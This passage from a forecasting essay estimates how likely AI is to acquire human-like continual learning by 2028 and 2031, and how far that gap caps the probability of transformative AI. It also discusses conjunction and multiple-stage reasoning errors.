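| **Base rate** | 6% / 13% | 17% / 34% | 44% / 66% |
| Scaling | 1% / 2% | 5% / 10% | 15% / 30% |
| Scaffolding | 1% / 3% | 5% / 10% | 15% / 30% |
| Modest research | 5% / 15% | 20% / 40% | 40% / 70% |
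| Paradigm shift | 2% / 8% | 5% / 15% | 5% / 20% |
| **All routes together** | 7% / 20% | 26% / 49% | 49% / 79% |
| Average on the odds scale | 6% / 17% | 21% / 42% | 47% / 73% |
| **Result after widening** | 10% / 22% | 26% / 43% | 47% / 69% |

In the middle column for 2031, the five years count as six because AI's help with research multiplies them by 1.2. The deficit's age plus ten is 11.5, so the base odds are 6/11.5 = 0.52. The chances for the routes already allow for AI's help, so the 1.2 doesn't apply to them. If the routes are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that the deficit closes. If one obstacle governs them all, the chance is 40%. The midpoint is 49%, or odds of 0.97. The geometric mean of the two odds is √(0.52 × 0.97) = 0.71, or 42%, and widening moves it to 43%.

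The forecasts from 2025 provide a rough check. Patel's even bet on 2032 implied about a 9% chance each year, and Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028 implied about 18%. If those rates held and the deficit remained at the end of 2026, Patel's rate would give 18% by the end of 2028 and 39% by the end of 2031, and Kokotajlo's would give 33% and 63%. The middle case lies between them on both dates. But neither man expected a constant rate, and Patel would presumably give higher numbers today.

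### Which judgement matters most

We can see which inputs matter by starting from the middle case for 2031, which gives 43%, and changing one input at a time to the sceptic's or the optimist's value.

| Input changed | Sceptic's value | Optimist's value |
|---|---|---|
| Modest research | 35% | 54% |
| Years added to the deficit's age | 37% | 49% |
| Factor for the cause | 39% | 47% |
| Overlap of the routes (one obstacle, or independent) | 40% | 47% |
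| Pace of research | 41% | 47% |
| Scaling | 43% | 45% |
| Scaffolding | 43% | 45% |
| Paradigm shift | 43% | 44% |

The chance that modest research succeeds changes the result by almost 20 points, more than any other number in the table, and it also makes the largest difference for 2028. Changing the definition matters even more, since the middle case for 2031 is 43% on the strong reading and 80% on the weak one. Two people who quote these numbers without saying which reading they mean could appear to disagree about AI when they don't.

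Evidence about research is therefore the most valuable to look for. HOPE's results come from small models and are weak evidence about a model a thousand times as large. A forecaster should raise the 40% for modest research considerably if somebody shows that self-distillation lets a large model improve at one job for several months without getting worse at others, and that a larger model gains more from it.

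Some warning should come before the strong deficit closes. Patel expects companies, eager to ship whatever they have, to release a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learns like a person. Kokotajlo imagined the early version as weekly, and later daily, extra training on data from real work. If nothing like this has appeared by the beginning of 2028, a system will have only a few months to become good enough to start the test, and even the optimist's 47% for that year should drop to a few percent.

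## Combining the result with the premise that the ability is necessary

On the middle estimate, there is a 57% chance that by the end of 2031 no AI will have shown that it can learn office jobs as a person does. But AI might transform the economy without this ability, so the chance that the lack of it prevents transformative AI by then is lower than 57%.

Suppose a friend on the mainland wants to come to your wedding on an island. You think there is a 70% chance that the ferry is his only way across and, if it is, a 40% chance that a storm will stop it. The chance that a storm keeps him away is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, so the chance that he comes is at most 72%. It may be lower, since he could also fall ill.

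Similarly, if an ability is necessary and AI still lacks it at date T, transformative AI has not arrived. The whole probability of transformative AI has to come from the other cases, so

P(transformative AI by T) ≤ 1 − P(necessary) × P(still open at T, given necessary).

With 0.7 and 0.4, the argument from a missing ability rules out transformative AI in 28% of cases, which leaves a ceiling of 72%. The forecaster then multiplies the ceiling by the chance of transformative AI in the remaining cases. If that chance is 50%, the estimate is 36%. If the 50% already includes a discount for the missing ability, the forecaster counts the same obstacle twice.

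To be 90% sure from this argument alone that transformative AI won't arrive by T, someone needs to be about 95% sure of each premise, since 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Anyone less than 90% sure of either premise can't reach 90%, however sure they are of the other. In 2022 Marcus put exactly 90% on AGI needing a paradigm shift, so to reach 90% he would have had to be certain that none would come in time. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years. Combining the two numbers gives a 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% chance that AGI is ruled out for those three years, so its chance of arriving is at most about a third. Marcus also counts smaller changes as paradigm shifts, and one of those is more likely to come within three years, so the limit is higher under his definition.

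We can't estimate the probability that the ability is necessary from past cases, because no one has built transformative AI yet. Thoughtful people also disagree widely about whether the ability is necessary. The best approach is therefore to treat this probability as an input and see what each value implies. The table gives the maximum probability of transformative AI by date T.

| Chance that the ability is necessary | 20% still open at T | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
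|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 88% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 53% |
| 70% | 86% | 72% | 58% | 44% | 34% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 46% | 28% | 15% |
| 95% | 81% | 62% | 43% | 24% | 10% |

### Why the premises depend on each other

The second probability in the formula assumes that the ability is necessary, which can change how likely the deficit is to stay open. If learning on the job is a deep part of intelligence, as Byrnes thinks, AI probably needs it and engineers will probably struggle to add it. But if it mostly consists of storing and finding notes, AI can probably do a great deal without it, and engineers can probably add it soon.

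Suppose the two views are equally likely. On the deep view, the ability has a 90% chance of being necessary and the deficit has an 80% chance of remaining. On the shallow view, both chances are 30%. Multiplying within each view gives the chance that the ability is both necessary and still missing, which is 72% on the deep view and 9% on the shallow view, for an average of 40.5%. A forecaster who instead averaged first would multiply 60% by 55% and get 33%, making the sceptic's argument look weaker than it is.

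Commercial pressure, however, raises the odds that the ability will be added. If AI agents keep failing at customers' work because they can't learn, their makers will lose sales and put more researchers on the problem. A forecaster who assumes that the ability is necessary should also consider how hard companies would try to add it.

### Mixing two readings

A more demanding reading of a deficit makes the ability less likely to be necessary but more likely to still be absent at T. Learning any office job as well as a person, for example, might have a 30% chance of being necessary and an 80% chance of being absent, so the chance that both premises hold is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. For a less demanding reading, such as remembering what a user said last month, the chances might be 90% and 20%, which gives 18%.

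The argument can easily sound much stronger than that if a listener switches between readings. Using the weak reading, the listener agrees that AI surely has to remember things. Using the strong one, they agree that AI surely won't learn like a person any time soon. Multiplying the higher probability from each reading gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which neither reading supports on its own.

There is a legitimate way to use both readings. On these numbers, there is a 30% chance that transformative AI needs the strong ability, a 60% chance that it needs only the weak one, and a 10% chance that it needs neither. If these needs tell us nothing about how fast the deficits close, the argument blocks

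0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%.

The same method handles partial closing. An AI that learned four office jobs out of ten would fail a test that demands nine, but those four jobs might make up a large share of the economy. Suppose that half of the 30% belongs to a middle level, where four jobs would be enough, and that this level has a 55% chance of still being out of reach at T. The blocked share falls to

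0.15 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 32%.

### Substitutes and delays

People have to learn on the job partly because nobody can copy an experienced colleague. A company that trained one model on the records of ten thousand bookkeepers could sell copies to every firm, and those copies might do most bookkeeping without learning anything new. If they did, the premise that AI needs to learn on the job would be false.

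Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that language models will probably need continual learning to be truly useful economically, and that very long contexts are one way to get it. It reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. Six months of office work comes to about 6 million tokens. A model that can take in one million tokens today would reach that length in about six months at the current pace, or in about 20 months if growth were threefold a year. Epoch AI warns that this would also take a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms, since such long contexts would otherwise be too slow or expensive. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

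A forecaster can count notes and long contexts either as ways for AI to gain continual learning or as ways to do without it, but not as both. The tests for continual learning described earlier allow any scaffolding, so an AI that learns a job from its notes passes. With these tests, a substitute should lower the probability that continual learning is necessary only if it lets AI transform the economy without passing them.

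After a deficit closes, firms also need time to buy the new system, reorganise work around it and find out where it fails. If this takes two years, transformative AI by the end of 2031 requires the deficit to close by the end of 2029, so the relevant probability is the one for that earlier date. Assuming a constant hazard rate between 2028 and 2031, the middle estimate of the probability that the strong deficit is still open is 68% at the end of 2029 and 57% at the end of 2031. Alexander's argument that companies already have the data centres for a new paradigm is a good reason to expect a short delay before they build such a system. It is weaker evidence that hospitals or law firms will adopt it quickly.

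### Several deficits at once

Most sceptics name more than one missing ability. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* lists five from his interviews: continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and the invention of new hypotheses. If transformative AI needs all five and each has an 80% chance of being added by some date, the chance that all five are added by then depends on how they are related.

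| Relation between the five | Chance that all five close |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| Each has a 95% chance in half of the possible worlds and 65% in the other half | 44% |
| They close together or not at all | 80% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because automated AI research would probably speed up work on all five and a collapse in funding would slow all of them down. In the better half of the possible worlds, all five close with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. In the worse half, the probability is 0.65⁵ ≈ 12%, and the average is 44%.

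But transformative AI may not need all five abilities. If each has a 50% chance of being necessary for it, each deficit has a 10% chance of blocking it. If the deficits are independent, the ceiling on the probability of transformative AI is 0.9⁵, or 59%, instead of 33%.

The list may also be too short. According to the forum post, Hassabis doesn't seem sure he knows everything that is missing. The forecaster should therefore multiply by the chance that the list includes every necessary ability AI lacks. If that chance is 80%, the 44% becomes 36%.

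### The conjunction rule and the multiple-stage fallacy

Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. Kamala Harris was at least as likely to become the next president as to become president after Biden's removal from office, because removal was only one of the ways she could take office.

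Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, use a negligence case to explain a puzzle that this rule creates for courts. The plaintiff has to prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. If each has a probability of 0.6, each is more likely true than false, but the whole claim appears to have a probability of only 0.6³ = 0.216.

That multiplication treats the three facts as independent. If they were always true or false together, the probability would be 0.6. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* discusses the Clark case, in which a paediatrician multiplied probabilities to work out the chance of two cot deaths in one family. Deaths in the same family may share a cause, so two of them could be much more likely than he calculated.

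In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most an even chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave about 75%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns of three errors in estimates of this kind:

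1. People don't sufficiently imagine what they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well.
2. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it.
3. They give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

The five deficits illustrate the first error. In the row with two kinds of world, each deficit starts with an 80% chance of closing, but once four have closed, we are probably in the better kind of world, and the chance for the fifth rises to 90%. As an example of the second error, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place.

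Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the success of the earlier steps and saw no other likely path to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He admits that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes. He also admits that his first version had so many items labelled "other" that they alone made failure 75% likely, which is a good reason to make one allowance for unnamed deficits instead of one for every item on the list. He defends the method because businesses use it to predict what share of people will complete a series of steps, where it works much better than guessing the total.

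Kaufman is right that if every stage is necessary, the chance of the outcome is the product of the conditional probabilities. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in the probabilities people assign, and they are easy to make.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares describes the third error more precisely in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. Soares observes that someone who feels unsure about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two. Soares was trying to avoid this error when he assigned his own probabilities, but he still got a lower answer with more steps, 77% for the three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step version.

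Carlsmith replies that some claims do consist of many parts. For example, the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. He recommends finding whatever links the stages and making it a premise of its own. In Trump's case, it might be how good a campaigner he was. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he grants that extra premises tend to lower the estimate and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so he treats estimates based on his premises as lower bounds.

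### The sceptic's chain and the optimist's

All three of Yudkowsky's errors can affect a sceptic's list of missing abilities. If ten gaps were independent and each had an 80% chance of closing, the chance of all ten closing would be only 11%, and a sceptic can always find another gap to add. Some items may also be duplicates. The forum post notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" for the same thing. Counting both would wrongly lower the estimated chance that every gap closes from 33% to 26%.

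The optimist's claim that every gap will close in time is also a conjunction. If each of five gaps has a 90% chance of closing in time and they are independent, the chance that all five close is 59%, though someone who gives those odds may feel about 90% sure. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the path to AGI may be shorter than expected if recent techniques scale "and no other major obstacle emerges". If each of these conditions has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance that both hold is 36%.

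Optimists can also exaggerate the odds by listing alternatives. If ten proposed methods for continual learning each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%, but only if their chances are independent.

Compounding a yearly probability over many years has the same effect. Harms, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of someone who thinks 99% "feels reasonable" as humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year, which implies a 63% chance of extinction within a century. A curve built from hazard rates can go wrong in the same way. A 10% chance each year compounds to 88% over twenty years, which is too high if the yearly chance falls as a deficit ages.

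The blogger Harms was answering had multiplied five probabilities to get a 2.6% chance of extinction. He defended this by pointing out that people also err by forgetting to multiply, and that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Harms replies that calling a probability conditional isn't enough, because imagining the world in which the earlier steps have happened takes real effort. Both points are fair, and they apply equally to a chain of steps that leads to transformative AI and to one that rules it out.

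Soares's remedy is to list the conditions that must all hold for each side of a question to be right. The case for transformative AI by 2040 might require that all five gaps close (44%), nothing else stands in the way (80%), and the economy has time to change (70%), which multiply to 25%. The case against might require that at least one gap stays open (56%) and that transformative AI needs the missing ability (60%), which gives 33%.

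One chain gives at least a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the other gives at least a 33% chance that it won't arrive by then, so the chance that it will is between 25% and 67%. The 42 points between those limits are for cases that neither chain covers, such as a gap that stays open but turns out not to matter. A sceptic who quotes only the 25% and an optimist who quotes only the 67% could be using the same estimates.

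### Continual learning by 2028 and 2031

The next table applies the bound to the strong reading of continual learning. For each of the three sets of closing probabilities worked out earlier, it gives the maximum probability of transformative AI by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2031.

| Chance that the strong ability is necessary | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% / 77% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% |
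| 50% | 55% / 61% | 63% / 72% | 74% / 85% |
| 70% | 37% / 45% | 48% / 60% | 63% / 78% |
| 90% | 19% / 30% | 33% / 49% | 52% / 72% |

Even someone who accepts the sceptic's figures and is certain that the ability is necessary gets a ceiling of 22% for 2031, so this argument can't justify 90% confidence for that date. For 2028, the ceiling is exactly 10%. A forecaster who agrees with Byrnes that the ability is both deep and hard to add should use one of the lower rows in the sceptic's column.

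On the weak reading, a 90% chance of necessity and the middle estimates give ceilings of 70% for 2028 and 82% for 2031. The 2028 ceiling is lower than the one the strong reading gives with a 30% chance of necessity, because there is still a one-in-three chance that AI won't have passed the weak test by then.

Combining the readings, with a 30% chance that transformative AI needs the strong ability and a 60% chance that it needs only the weak one, gives these ceilings:

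| | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 43% | 58% | 75% |
| End of 2031 | 55% | 71% | 86% |

If the economy needs two years to absorb the new systems, the middle ceiling for 2031 drops from 71% to 63%. The estimates already include part of that delay, since an AI has to work for six months to pass the strong test.

The two premises matter about equally. In the middle column for the strong reading, raising the chance that continual learning is necessary from 30% to 90% lowers the ceiling for 2031 by 34 points. With that chance held at 70%, moving from the optimist's closing estimates to the sceptic's lowers the ceiling by 33 points. People who argue about continual learning mostly argue about when it will arrive, but finding out how far AI can transform office work without it could change the forecast about as much.
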